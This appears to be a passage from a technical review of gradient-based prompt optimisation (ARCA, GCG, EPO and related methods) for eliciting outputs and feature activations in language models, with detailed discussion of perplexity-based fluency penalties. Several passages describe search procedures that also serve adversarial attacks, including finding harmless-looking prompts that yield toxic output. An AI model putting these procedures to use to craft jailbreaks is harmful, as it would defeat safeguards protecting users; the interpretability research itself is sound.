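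ARCA was tested by fixing an output in advance and searching for a prompt that made GPT-2 produce it. For three-token outputs, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs on average, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for a search based on Gumbel-softmax. These rates count only the outputs for which at least one run of any method succeeded. When the output was the name of a US senator, the success rates were 72% for ARCA and 58% for AutoPrompt. Restricting the prompt to lowercase tokens reduced them to 55% for ARCA and 30% for AutoPrompt.

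Jones and colleagues attribute these gains to averaging, because the other main difference between the methods has no effect when the output is fixed. ARCA computes many more gradients per step than AutoPrompt but finished much sooner, so the extra gradients don't seem to make the comparison unfair.

The other difference concerns the probability of the tokens being chosen, and it matters for any search with a fluency penalty. A token contributes to the cross-entropy of a text through its own probability given the tokens before it, and it also changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding captures only the effect on later tokens, so it is zero at the last position, even if the token there is very improbable.

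When ARCA updates a token in the output, it therefore computes the missing part exactly. This takes one forward pass for the whole vocabulary, since a language model already gives a probability to every possible next token. In an experiment where the search had to choose both a harmless prompt and a toxic output, AutoPrompt found no pair that met the conditions, whereas ARCA found such pairs reliably for every combination of lengths and both models tested.

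Many of the prompts that produced the output were gibberish. To get more natural ones, Jones and colleagues added the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens to the score, with a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1. The average log-probability is the negative cross-entropy, so this is the same kind of fluency penalty as λH. They also made some prompts begin with fixed words such as "She said".

Thompson and colleagues took the gradient of the full score, including the fluency term. They thought that handling the fluency term separately, as an attack called AutoDAN does, would probably be more reliable, but decided against it because it would have added another setting to tune.

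### GCG: sample swaps across the whole prompt

AutoPrompt and ARCA spend each step on one position, even if the token there is already the best available. GCG considers all positions in every round. Thompson and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues describe the same basic procedure:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current prompt to get an estimate for every token at every position.
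2. At each position, keep the k tokens with the best estimates.
3. Create a number of candidate prompts. For each one, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate, keep the one with the best true score and repeat.

GCG takes the gradient only at the current tokens, as HotFlip and AutoPrompt do. EPO produces new candidates the same way, but for a population of prompts with different fluency penalties.

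The random draws make GCG quite different from AutoPrompt. Thompson and colleagues used 12 positions and k = 512, so the shortlists contained 6,144 swaps. Each round tested 32 of them for each prompt and skipped more than 99%. But the search can compare swaps at different positions in the prompt and take whichever helps most.

Some positions in a prompt matter much more than others. Thompson and colleagues measured this by using the same gradient step to propose 32 replacements for each token of a finished prompt, then recording how much each one reduced the activation. If even the best replacement causes a large drop, the feature depends on that exact token, but if only the worst one does, several other tokens would work nearly as well. For a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, the tokens near the end of the prompt mattered most, while the layer-17 neuron that responds to entertainment marketing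 also depended on much earlier tokens.

Thompson and colleagues suggested adding ARCA's averaging to this kind of search but did not try it. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so computing 32 gradients, each of which requires both passes, takes about as much computation as testing 96 more candidates. It isn't clear that averaging would improve the shortlist enough to justify this.

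### How accurate the estimates are for SAE latents

Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate directly on 50 latents from Gemma 2 2B, ten from each of five levels of difficulty. They had already run GCG on six prompts in parallel for each latent. Of those six, they took the prompts that had ended with the highest and lowest activations and retraced the edits that had led to each. At every stage, they generated 128 new candidates from the same prompt. They made 64 by the usual gradient method, drawing from the top 1,024 tokens, and 64 by sampling from tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that position.

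They then checked where the tokens that had increased the activation stood in the gradient ranking. Among the gradient-chosen swaps, these tokens were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks, whereas they would have been concentrated near the top if the estimate were accurate. Since the candidates were drawn at random from those ranks, a token near the bottom of the shortlist was almost as likely to raise the activation as one near the top.

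The size of the improvements varied more with rank, and the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The ranking is thus a poor guide to whether a swap will help at all, but the few swaps that help a lot are more common near the top.

Gradients are still useful for choosing tokens, despite the even spread among the top 1,024. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so these are the best-ranked 0.4%, and comparing them with each other can't show whether they are better than the rest. When Cardoso and colleagues also tried tokens drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked tokens produced more of the improvements. *AtP* recommends a similar check for attribution patching, which is to test random samples of the components with low estimated effects. The gradient is also worth computing in a complete search, at least for prompts that steer a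 chatbot's persona. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) got worse results with random swaps in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*.

Many of the improvements among the model-sampled swaps were near the top of the gradient ranking, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, was at the very bottom. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the estimate also systematically undervalues such tokens. This may be because a full stop or a line break changes how the model attends to the text around it, and gradients predict such shifts in attention badly.

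It is unclear how strong this bias is, because the result is a count of improvements, not a success rate. Language models often predict punctuation, so there may have been many punctuation candidates, and even a low success rate would then produce a cluster of improvements. Either way, some useful swaps rank too low to make any practical shortlist.

### How long the shortlist should be

In AutoPrompt and ARCA, the length of the shortlist mostly affects how much compute the search needs, because every token on it requires a forward pass. In GCG, compute depends on how many candidates the search draws, and k determines how much those draws depend on the gradient ranking. If k is 1, the search draws only the top-ranked token at each position. The gradient has no influence if k is as large as the vocabulary. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) describes an experiment with a vocabulary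 of only two tokens, where any k above 1 would include both and remove the gradient's influence, so the experiment used k = 1.

The results from Cardoso and colleagues are a reason to keep k small. If the largest gains are near the top of the ranking, a search should test top-ranked tokens often, which is unlikely with a long shortlist. With k = 512, a round of 32 candidates has only a 47% chance of including a token from the top ten at its position. With k = 32, about ten of the 32 candidates will come from the top ten.

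But a search also exhausts a short list sooner, because the gradient and the shortlists stay the same until the prompt changes. A 12-token prompt with k = 32 has 384 possible swaps, and a search that tests 32 per round will have made 384 draws after 12 rounds without progress. After that, most of its candidates are repeats. With k = 512, it reaches the same point after 192 rounds. The lower ranks are worth reaching because they contain nearly as many helpful swaps as the higher ranks, though most of those swaps give smaller improvements.

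Thompson and colleagues used k = 32 in their work on attacks and k = 512 for studying features. In their experience, a lower k led to faster convergence but much less fluent prompts. They suggested starting with a small k to make quick progress, then increasing it during the run so that the search still has new swaps to try when the easy gains are gone. This is only a rule of thumb, because they hadn't tested the settings systematically, but it agrees well with the later measurements. Cardoso and colleagues kept k at 512 throughout their comparison of search methods, so the effect of changing k is still unmeasured for SAE latents.

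Results from a different task give some support for longer shortlists. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports a gradient-based method for reconstructing a text from a model's internal activations. When the method got a token right, that token had usually reached the top of the ranking within 300 steps. When it got one wrong, the correct token typically never came close to the top, however long the optimisation ran, so the only remedy was to consider more candidates. The settings therefore range from 100 candidates for a fast run to 10,000 for an accurate one. The parallel is loose, because each position in that task has a single correct token, whereas many different tokens can raise a feature's activation.

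Even a list of 10,000 candidates would not include the punctuation at the bottom of the ranking. A search can find those swaps only if some proposals come from another source. The model's own predictions are convenient because they need no backward pass. When Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT, each round was equally likely to use gradient-chosen or model-sampled swaps.

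## Measuring whether a prompt is fluent

The cross-entropy H in the penalty term of f − λH can be computed with the model that contains the feature or with any other language model. The prompt's perplexity is called self-perplexity in the first case and reference-model perplexity in the second.

### Which model should judge the text

Self-perplexity takes almost no extra compute, because the forward pass that gives the activation also gives the probability of every token. The exception is a feature in an early layer, since a search without a fluency penalty could stop the pass at that layer. A reference model needs its own forward pass for every candidate, and also a backward pass in every round if the search uses its gradient.

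With a large reference model, these passes can take up most of the compute. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) used a search much like GCG to rewrite English sentences so that translation models would make more mistakes. The first phase, guided by two small models, took about 10 hours on one graphics card. The second phase, which lowered the perplexity of the results under Qwen 2.5-72B, took about 95 hours on two cards for half as many texts. Using the large model only to score candidates took about three hours.

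A reference model can guide the search with gradients only if it and the model under study share a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The search adds the activation gradient to the fluency gradient. Each has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, so the sum makes sense only if each entry stands for the same token in both. In practice, this mostly limits the choice to models from the same family.

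A reference model that only scores finished prompts can have any tokeniser, because the program turns the prompt back into text and tokenises it again. Kalikman and colleagues did this between their two phases because the small models and Qwen have different vocabularies. But per-token averages from different tokenisers aren't comparable. A 12-token text that averages 3.7 nats per token totals 44.4 nats. If another model gives the text the same total probability but splits it into 10 tokens, the average is 4.4 nats, and the perplexity rises from 40 to 85. Dividing the total by the number of characters avoids this problem.

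The main risk of self-perplexity is that the same network supplies the activation and scores the text's fluency. If a quirk of the network makes it assign high probability to an odd string, the search can exploit that quirk. Some features may also contribute to the network's predictions. For example, a latent that responds to repeated words might help the model predict the next repeat, so repeated words would raise the activation and lower the perplexity penalty.

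In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity with a separate model, OLMo2-13B, for a related reason. They were comparing ways of steering a model's output, some of which change its activations directly, and they didn't know how the steering had altered the model's own probabilities.

Besides requiring little compute, self-perplexity measures more directly whether a prompt resembles the text that the model under study normally handles. This matters to a researcher who wants to know how a feature behaves in ordinary use. A stronger reference model is probably better for readability. Thompson and colleagues report that larger reference models produced prompts that were easier for people to understand, but this is only an impression, since they didn't measure it and used Pythia-12B for both the feature and the fluency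 penalty in their published experiments.

### Why a fixed threshold misleads

Short texts have higher perplexities than long ones, even when equally well written. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Perplexities varied very widely for passages shorter than 25 tokens, with most between 100 and 1,000, and became fairly stable only above 100 tokens.

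One of their examples is a sentence about the emperor Nero's obsession with popularity, which has a perplexity of 187.9 on its own. The sentence before it has a perplexity of 77.3, and the two together have a perplexity of 60.6. This implies that the perplexity of the Nero sentence falls to about 40 when the other sentence precedes it, because the context makes its words much easier to predict.

Longer texts can score far lower. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on hiding watermarks in generated text, reports a median perplexity of 4.22, or 1.4 nats, for 200-token texts written by Llama 2 7B, whereas the 12-token slices of the Pile scored 3.7 nats. Besides the difference in length, machine-written text tends to be predictable, and the judge, Gemma 4 31B, is much stronger than Pythia. Still, a threshold that suits one case is useless for the other. *Look It Up* includes perplexity only because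 it is customary in watermarking research, and describes it as unreliable, especially for short texts.

Thompson and colleagues based their limit on slices of the Pile of the right length. Two standard deviations above the average for those slices is 5.9 nats, so they treated anything below 6 nats, a perplexity of about 400, as within the normal range. In ContextBench, Graham and colleagues accepted prompts between 3 and 9 nats, or perplexities from about 20 to 8,100. Their prompts for SAE latents were 36 tokens long.

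The prompts below all come from searches on Pythia-12B by Thompson and colleagues, and give an idea of what these limits let through.

| Prompt | Perplexity | Nats per token | Below 6 | Between 3 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." | 25 | 3.2 | yes | yes |
| "canine not running and shown by 1. >The" | 341 | 5.8 | yes | yes |
| "naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m" | 1,204 | 7.1 | no | yes |
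| "UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA" | 3,596 | 8.2 | no | yes |
| "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un" | 14,559 | 9.6 | no | no |

Even the limit of 6 nats allows a prompt that few people would call fluent, and the limit of 9 allows gibberish. For a 12-token text, 9 nats is nearly five standard deviations above the average. The 9-nat limit is even more lenient for 36 tokens, since longer texts normally score lower.

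The lower limit of 3 nats has the opposite problem of excluding a good deal of ordinary text. It is only about 0.6 standard deviations below the average for 12-token slices of the Pile. Graham and colleagues chose the band to match the range they observed in human text, and they note that very low values often come from repeating a word.

The paper's counts suggest that the band removes many fluent texts. In the tests that scored SAE latents by maximum activation, it kept 754 of EPO's 838 prompts (90%), 79% of the dataset examples, and only 43% of the texts by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had been asked for fluent sentences. GPT-4o was probably the most fluent of the three sources, and its missing texts were presumably too predictable rather than too strange.

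The same band worked much better in the story task, where each method rewrites a single sentence. It kept all 67 sentences written by people, 95% of GPT-4o's, 40% of EPO's and none of GCG's.

### Why repetition scores as fluent

After a word has appeared several times in a row, a language model gives a high probability to another copy. Each new copy then adds almost nothing to the total negative log-probability but increases the number of tokens, so the average falls. Suppose the first "quite" in a prompt adds 9 nats, the second 5, the third 1 and each later one 0.1. Twelve copies total 15.9 nats, an average of 1.3, which makes them far more fluent by this measure than a typical sentence.

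These numbers are invented, but the effect is real. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last token of each Wikipedia passage 12 times, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 35. Repeating the last ten tokens 12 times reduced it to 4.8. A few extreme passages inflate the original average, but after 12 repeats of the last token, only 0.36% of the passages had a higher perplexity than before.

Adding a single copy of the last token raised the perplexity of 70% of the passages, while adding three copies raised it for only 25%. A search that makes one swap at a time therefore often has to accept a small increase in perplexity before repetition starts to lower it. A high activation can outweigh that increase, for example if the feature responds to the repeated word. In the later Gemma runs from the latent 234 study, some of the strongest prompts for a latent that responds to "quite" contained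 many repetitions of that word.

Measuring perplexity with a separate model doesn't solve this, because other language models continue patterns too. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) compares methods for changing a model's output by editing its activations, and uses a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B, to measure the perplexity of the output. The perplexities didn't match separate ratings of coherence, and the paper suggests this is because highly repetitive text got low perplexity. Macocco and colleagues also found that repetition could distort the perplexities from OLMo2-13B.

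One remedy is to stop rewarding text for being more predictable than necessary. Cardoso and colleagues let the user of ADAPT set a threshold τ, and they penalize a prompt only for the amount by which its cross-entropy H exceeds τ. This replaces H in the score with max(0, H − τ). With τ at 4 nats, neither an ordinary sentence at 3.7 nor a string of repeats at 1.3 is penalized. The repeats can still score higher if they activate the feature more, but their lower cross-entropy no longer raises their score.

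### Why generic text scores well

A text can also have low perplexity because it is about something common. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) show how the probability of a text depends on how likely people are to express its message and how likely they are to do so with or without grammatical errors. In symbols, P(s) is the sum of P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m) over all messages m, where g records whether the wording is grammatical.

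A language model can give a grammatical sentence a lower probability than an ungrammatical one if the grammatical sentence says something unusual. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. In tests on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, Hu and colleagues confirmed that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical text poorly when the sentences have different meanings. It works better for comparing two versions of the same message. A fluency threshold applies one limit to prompts about different things, so it relies on the less reliable kind of comparison.

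This can pull a search away from the subject that a feature represents. In one run by Kalikman and colleagues, the first phase turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second phase, which only minimised perplexity, ended with "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The result is good English, but it now describes a scene at a market. A feature search must also maintain an activation, so the drift should be weaker, but every word that the feature doesn't depend on can still become more generic.

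Cross-entropy also doesn't penalize a prompt for ending mid-word or mid-sentence, because it scores each token based only on the tokens before it. For example, "KESTON has not escaped entirely un", from the experiments by Thompson and colleagues, has a perplexity of 57. This lack of a penalty is reasonable when comparing prompts with slices of a corpus, which also break off in the middle, but most people wouldn't call such a prompt fluent.

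Linguists have corrections for some of these effects, which they use to predict how acceptable people will find a sentence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews one called SLOR. It subtracts the log-probability that the words would have from their frequency alone, then divides by length:

SLOR = (log P_m(s) − log P_u(s)) / n.

P_m is the language model's probability for the text, P_u is the product of the frequencies of its words and n is the text's length. The score barely penalises a rare word if the context makes it much more likely than usual. This would suit features for specialised subjects, although a search might raise the score by combining rare words that usually occur together.

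Another correction, PenLP, divides the log-probability by ((5 + n)/6)^0.8 instead of n. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) uses it to compare sentences of different lengths. Tripling n from 12 to 36 tokens only doubles this divisor, which offsets some of the advantage that longer texts have. PenLP doesn't change the ranking when prompt length is fixed, but it could help in a search that inserts tokens, where padding a prompt with predictable words lowers the average cross-entropy.

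### Odd fragments at the start of a prompt

The first token of a prompt has no text before it, so its probability depends only on the marker that starts every input. The researchers who studied latent 234 found that Gemma concentrated this probability on fragments such as " increa", " secon" and " maneu", which soon became the first tokens of their prompts.

They first checked whether the fragments were winning because of how the search proposed tokens, since it drew many of its candidates from the model's own predictions. The fragments kept winning when they turned this off, so the fluency penalty itself was favouring them. A fragment with 4 nats less surprisal than an ordinary opening word lowers the average surprisal of a 20-token prompt by 0.2 nats. If the feature depends only on the last few words, opening with a fragment does not reduce the activation, so nothing offsets this advantage.

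Their model was a chat-trained version of Gemma, which normally receives a fixed prefix that opens the user's turn. Adding that prefix before the prompt made the first tokens sensible, although they still weren't very varied. Another option would be to leave the first token out of the average, but then the penalty would affect that token only through the tokens that follow.

### How well cross-entropy matches human ratings

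Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate the fluency of 80 sentences from the story task, 20 from each of four methods, on a scale from 0 (completely unnatural) to 5 (perfectly natural). The average ratings were very reliable (0.95, where 1 is perfect). Ranking the sentences by cross-entropy gave almost the same order as ranking them by human rating (rank correlation 0.94).

This is good evidence that cross-entropy can tell fluent sentences from gibberish, but 80 sentences from one task can't show much more. It is also unclear where the sentences came from, because one of the four methods is a variant of EPO that the paper elsewhere says it left out of the story task. The sentences ranged from GPT-4o's polished prose to the output of token swaps, which makes a high correlation easier to get. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, a correlation of 0.94 falls to about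 0.57 among texts whose cross-entropies vary only a quarter as much. A researcher choosing between two fairly readable prompts is comparing texts in this narrower range.

Kalikman and colleagues got a very different result when they optimised text for perplexity directly. They asked people to rate five versions of each of 25 texts from 1 to 5 for grammar and for how plausible the text would be online. Three of the versions are shown here. For the whole-word version, they swapped only complete words and used Qwen's perplexity only to choose the final text.

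| Version | Average perplexity | Grammar | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 69.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Whole-word swaps | 224.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Optimised for low perplexity | 68.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Measured with Qwen, the optimised texts were as fluent as the originals, but people rated them about 1.6 points lower on both scales. The whole-word texts had more than three times the perplexity of the optimised texts but got slightly better ratings. This difference in ratings is small enough to be chance, but the gap between both versions and the originals is not. The raters used the scales quite differently. Their agreement on grammar was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.41 after correcting for each rater's average and spread.

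The two studies are compatible. Perplexity is a useful measure of fluency for text that wasn't optimised for it, and it becomes less reliable the harder a search optimises it. Qwen 2.5-72B is far larger than the judges in most feature searches and was independent of the model that estimated translation difficulty, so using a large, separate judge doesn't prevent this loss of reliability. EPO also optimises perplexity, particularly at high values of λ, so the final prompts should get a second check with a measure that the search didn't use.

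### Other judges and combined penalties

The simplest second check is to count repeated words, which catches repetition that perplexity misses. Macocco and colleagues used the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In their tests on texts of up to 100 tokens, this ratio tracked fluency more closely than perplexity did. It is less informative for a 12-token prompt, where a second "the" lowers it noticeably, and it can't detect scrambled word order.

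A language model can also rate the text directly. Macocco and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 rate the fluency of about 1,200 texts as 0, 1 or 2, and compared its ratings with human ones. The ratings matched in 1,004 cases and differed by two points in only 15. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.62, which is usually considered substantial. This kind of rating is too coarse and slow to guide every swap, but it is practical for a few dozen finished prompts.

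The search can use a grammar classifier as a penalty. Kalikman and colleagues trained one on sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable, and used −log P(acceptable) as the penalty. They built it on the same base model as their estimate of translation difficulty, so the two shared a tokeniser and their gradients could be added. The first phase still produced the "shopping duo" sentence quoted earlier, so the penalty was evidently not enough to keep the text grammatical when the search could use word fragments.

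Restricting the vocabulary is cruder, but may work better. The whole-word version drew its replacements from a list of about 10,000 English words, which rules out non-words like "frontd". *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), which reconstructs prompts from a model's outputs, similarly tries allowing only common English tokens. But many features respond to code, punctuation or other languages, and a feature search with a restricted vocabulary would miss them.

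FLRT, a later attack by Thompson and Sklar, takes the gradients for its fluency penalty from several language models. A string must then have a high probability under all of them, which should make it harder to exploit the quirks of any one. But models with similar training data share many weaknesses, and averaging them won't give repetitive text a low probability. Combining different kinds of measure, such as a language model's probabilities and a count of repeated words, should help more.

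### Setting a threshold from real text

A threshold is easier to defend if it comes from real text of the same length as the prompts, scored in the same way. This calibration takes very little compute, since scoring 1,000 slices of real text is about one-seventieth as much work as testing the 76,800 candidates in each of Thompson and colleagues' runs.

1. Choose the judge and keep its tokeniser, start marker and any chat prefix the same as in the search.
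2. Cut about 1,000 slices from a suitable corpus, each with as many tokens as the prompts. Use code for a feature that responds to code, for example. If the prompts should start like sentences, start the slices at the beginning of sentences.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of each slice and find the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the 12-token slices of the Pile followed a bell curve, these would be about 1.9 and 5.5 nats, or perplexities of 7 and 245.
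4. Use the 95th percentile as the upper limit. Treat prompts below the 5th as suspicious, and check them for repetition and stock phrases before rejecting any.
5. Test the limits on slices with their words shuffled and on slices with one word repeated several times. If many of the shuffled slices pass, lower the upper limit or add another judge.
6. Read some prompts just above and just below the upper limit, and repeat the calibration whenever the prompt length or the judge changes.

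## Trading activation against fluency

A researcher can use a limit based on real text to decide which finished prompts to accept. The search itself needs another rule for how much extra activation justifies a given loss of fluency, because most swaps that raise the activation also make the text less fluent.

### The penalised objective

Thompson and colleagues score a prompt t of n tokens as

L(t) = f(t) − (λ/n)(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ),

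where f(t) is the activation and hᵢ is −ln p for the i-th token. The sum divided by n is the cross-entropy H, so this is f − λH written out in full.

The weight λ, in units of activation per nat, is the gain in activation needed to offset a one-nat increase in cross-entropy. A swap that changes the activation by Δf and the cross-entropy by ΔH improves the score only if Δf is greater than λΔH.

Dividing by n makes the penalty for a single unlikely word smaller in longer prompts. Suppose a swap replaces a word with one that is 6 nats less likely and leaves the probabilities of later tokens unchanged. In a 12-token prompt, H rises by 0.5, so with λ at 1 the swap has to add at least 0.5 to the activation. In a 36-token prompt, H rises by only 0.17, so the swap has to add only 0.17. Tripling the prompt length therefore requires tripling λ to keep the same penalty for each unlikely word.

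### Why no single λ suits every feature

Features with large activations need a larger λ (see the section on choosing a score). Features with activations on a similar scale can still need different values of λ. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons in Pythia-12B and listed the trade-offs it found. The highest activations were all between 3.4 and 6.8. The prompts below are the ones that score best when λ is 1.

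| Neuron | Prompt | Activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In" | 4.71 | 549 |
| Layer 7, neuron 1 | "The reason why Dadaab was created initially — the" | 1.98 | 112 |
| Layer 12, neuron 2 | "KESTON has not escaped entirely un" | 4.61 | 57 |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | "Theatre™ is the newest hit on TV, streaming online or" | 2.84 | 66 |
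| Layer 22, neuron 4 | "Wendel Code and SA 24-9:9 limited a" | 4.84 | 378 |
| Layer 27, neuron 5 | "wont win it. I think Jace is the best m" | 2.66 | 38 |

The six perplexities differ by up to a factor of 14. Raising λ to 1.8 would bring them all below 100, but the layer-7 neuron's best prompt would then have an activation of only 0.22. That neuron needs a smaller λ than the layer-22 neuron, and there was no way to know this before running the search.

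### How EPO works

EPO searches with several values of λ at once, so it doesn't have to settle on one. Thompson and colleagues used eight, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10: about 0.1, 0.19, 0.37, 0.72, 1.4, 2.7, 5.2 and 10. Each value has a slot that holds one prompt, and the eight prompts form the population.

1. Fill the slots with random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards on each prompt to get the gradient of its score, including the fluency term.
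3. Use the gradient to shortlist k = 512 replacement tokens at each position.
4. Make 32 children of each prompt. Each child differs from its parent in one token, drawn at random from the shortlists.
5. Run the model on all 256 children and record the activation and cross-entropy of each.
6. For each λ, find the child with the highest f − λH among all 256 and put it in that slot.
7. Repeat from step 2 for 300 rounds, with a restart every 30 rounds.

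GCG is the special case with a single prompt and a λ of zero.

The search fills all eight slots from the same pool of children, so a child of the λ = 0.1 prompt can take over the λ = 1.4 slot. This adds almost no computation, because the search has already measured every child's activation and fluency and only has to combine them with eight different weights. The published steps leave the parents out of the pool. Including them would need no further forward passes and would stop a slot from getting worse when every child scores lower than its current prompt.

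Selection is "with replacement", so one child can fill several slots. Thompson and colleagues found that forcing the slots to hold different prompts worked substantially worse. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that some slots would then have to take weaker prompts. Copies also still have some use, since each gets its own 32 children and its own gradient.

The drawback is that the population soon consists of closely related prompts. Cardoso and colleagues liken EPO to a single GCG search that uses extra compute to produce fluent variations of one prompt. The published results support this description, since eight of the 12 prompts listed for the layer-17 neuron contain the phrase "hit on TV, streaming online".

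The program restarts to escape local optima. At each restart, it draws a value of λ uniformly between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best under that value, and discards the rest. This leaves only one trade-off between activation and fluency, but Thompson and colleagues report that within 10 rounds the population is typically better at every level of fluency than it was before the restart.

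This range strongly favours fluent prompts. If a restart happened when the population matched the final list for the layer-12 neuron, the most fluent prompt would survive 96% of the time. For the layer-2 neuron, a prompt with an activation of −0.05 would survive 35% of the time. Some restarts therefore have to rebuild almost all of the activation, though this may do little harm if a strong prompt is only a few swaps away. Drawing λ evenly on a logarithmic scale would keep more of the strongly activating prompts.

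### What a run costs

Thompson and colleagues' 200-second runs on one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, averaged about two-thirds of a second per round of 256 candidates. Graham and colleagues measured 1.05 seconds per round on the same card with a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, but longer prompts of 36 tokens. They ran 150 rounds from each of three starting texts, or about eight minutes per latent.

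For their Gemma runs in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature*, the researchers who studied latent 234 kept eight prompts, with penalties from 1 to 20, and tested 128 candidates for each prompt in each of 750 rounds. They tested 768,000 candidates in total, ten times as many as in the original runs, in about five minutes. Cardoso and colleagues used six penalties from 0.1 to 15 and only 50 rounds when they tested EPO on Gemma 2 2B.

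A short run probably reduces fluency more than activation. When Thompson and colleagues tracked one run, much of the progress in later rounds was among the prompts with low cross-entropy. They also warn that EPO does not produce fluent text if its settings are poor.

### A worked frontier

EPO returns the Pareto frontier of the prompts it finds. For each prompt on the frontier, no other prompt found is both more fluent and more activating. The frontier for neuron 2 in layer 12 has seven prompts, and the last three columns give each prompt's score for three values of λ.

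| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "KESTON has not escaped entirely un" | 4.61 | 57 | 0.56 | 2.59 | 4.21 |
| "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un" | 4.95 | 85 | 0.51 | 2.73 | 4.51 |
| "MORESTON but has not escaped entirely un" | 5.11 | 106 | 0.45 | 2.78 | 4.64 |
| "TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un" | 6.00 | 642 | −0.46 | 2.77 | 5.35 |
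| "TeV. Yet our own modest on was not entirely escaped un" | 6.32 | 1,297 | −0.85 | 2.74 | 5.60 |
| "WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un" | 6.75 | 5,928 | −1.94 | 2.41 | 5.88 |
| "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un" | 6.78 | 14,559 | −2.81 | 1.99 | 5.82 |

The first prompt has a perplexity of 57.22, so its cross-entropy is ln 57.22 = 4.05 nats. With λ at 1, its score is 4.61 − 4.05 = 0.56, the highest in its column. The MORESTON prompt scores highest with λ at 0.5, and the WESTINGTON prompt scores highest with λ at 0.1.

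The result can be very sensitive to λ. In the λ = 0.5 column, four prompts have scores between 2.73 and 2.78, although their perplexities range from 85 to 1,297. A more activating prompt B overtakes prompt A when λ falls below

(f_B − f_A) / (H_B − H_A).

The first TeV prompt has an activation 0.89 higher than the MORESTON prompt and a cross-entropy 1.80 higher, so the winning prompt switches at λ = 0.494. Lowering λ from 0.50 to 0.49 therefore raises the winning prompt's perplexity from 106 to 642.

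The text becomes less fluent in stages. Apart from its invented name, the KESTON prompt reads like the start of a news sentence, perhaps one that continues with "unscathed". Adding "but" makes the grammar slightly worse and increases activation a little. In the first TeV prompt, "was not entirely escaped" is ungrammatical, and replacing "sum" with "on" makes the subject of the sentence ungrammatical too. By the WESTINGTON prompt, only about the last four tokens still make sense.

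All seven prompts contain "not", "entirely" and "escaped" and end in "un", so those words are the best clue to what the neuron responds to. But prompts from the same run may share words only because they descend from the same earlier prompt, which weakens the clue. Moving from MORESTON to WESTINGTON adds 1.64 to the activation, but a reader can't tell why from "ration per-It hardware".

### Prompts that no λ selects

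Each of these seven prompts scores highest for some value of λ, because the activation gained per extra nat falls with each step from one prompt to the next. The gains are 0.87, 0.71, 0.49, 0.46, 0.28 and 0.03. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, states that changing the weights in a weighted sum can reach every point on a frontier that bends this way throughout, but only the two ends of one that bends the other way. It therefore describes weighted sums as a problematic choice when the frontier's shape isn't known in advance.

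Feature searches run into this problem. Thompson and colleagues list 14 prompts for neuron 5 in layer 10, which responds to phrases like "for example". They picked the prompts from 60 runs as illustrations. No listed prompt beats any of the six below on both fluency and activation.

| End of the prompt | Activation | Nats per token | Wins when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | above 0.66 |
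| "with Source (For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.85 | never |
| "operated - example fo ple," | 8.45 | 6.96 | never |
| "to a topic, for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 | never |
| "used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | 0.06 to 0.66 |
| "%). example," | 10.16 | 8.16 | below 0.06 |

If all 14 prompts were in one pool, EPO's eight slots would hold only two of them. Five would hold the prompt with an activation of 7.34, and three would hold the one with 10.13. A researcher with a limit of 7.5 nats would want the "EX'd" prompt, but no choice of λ would return it.

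The published frontiers for the six neurons probably have gaps of this kind. They contain 45 prompts in total, and in all six the gain per nat falls at every step, which would be unlikely if the frontiers were complete. The program probably picked the listed prompts by maximising f − λH for many values of λ. It must also have drawn on prompts from earlier rounds, because the 12 prompts for the layer-17 neuron wouldn't fit into eight slots.

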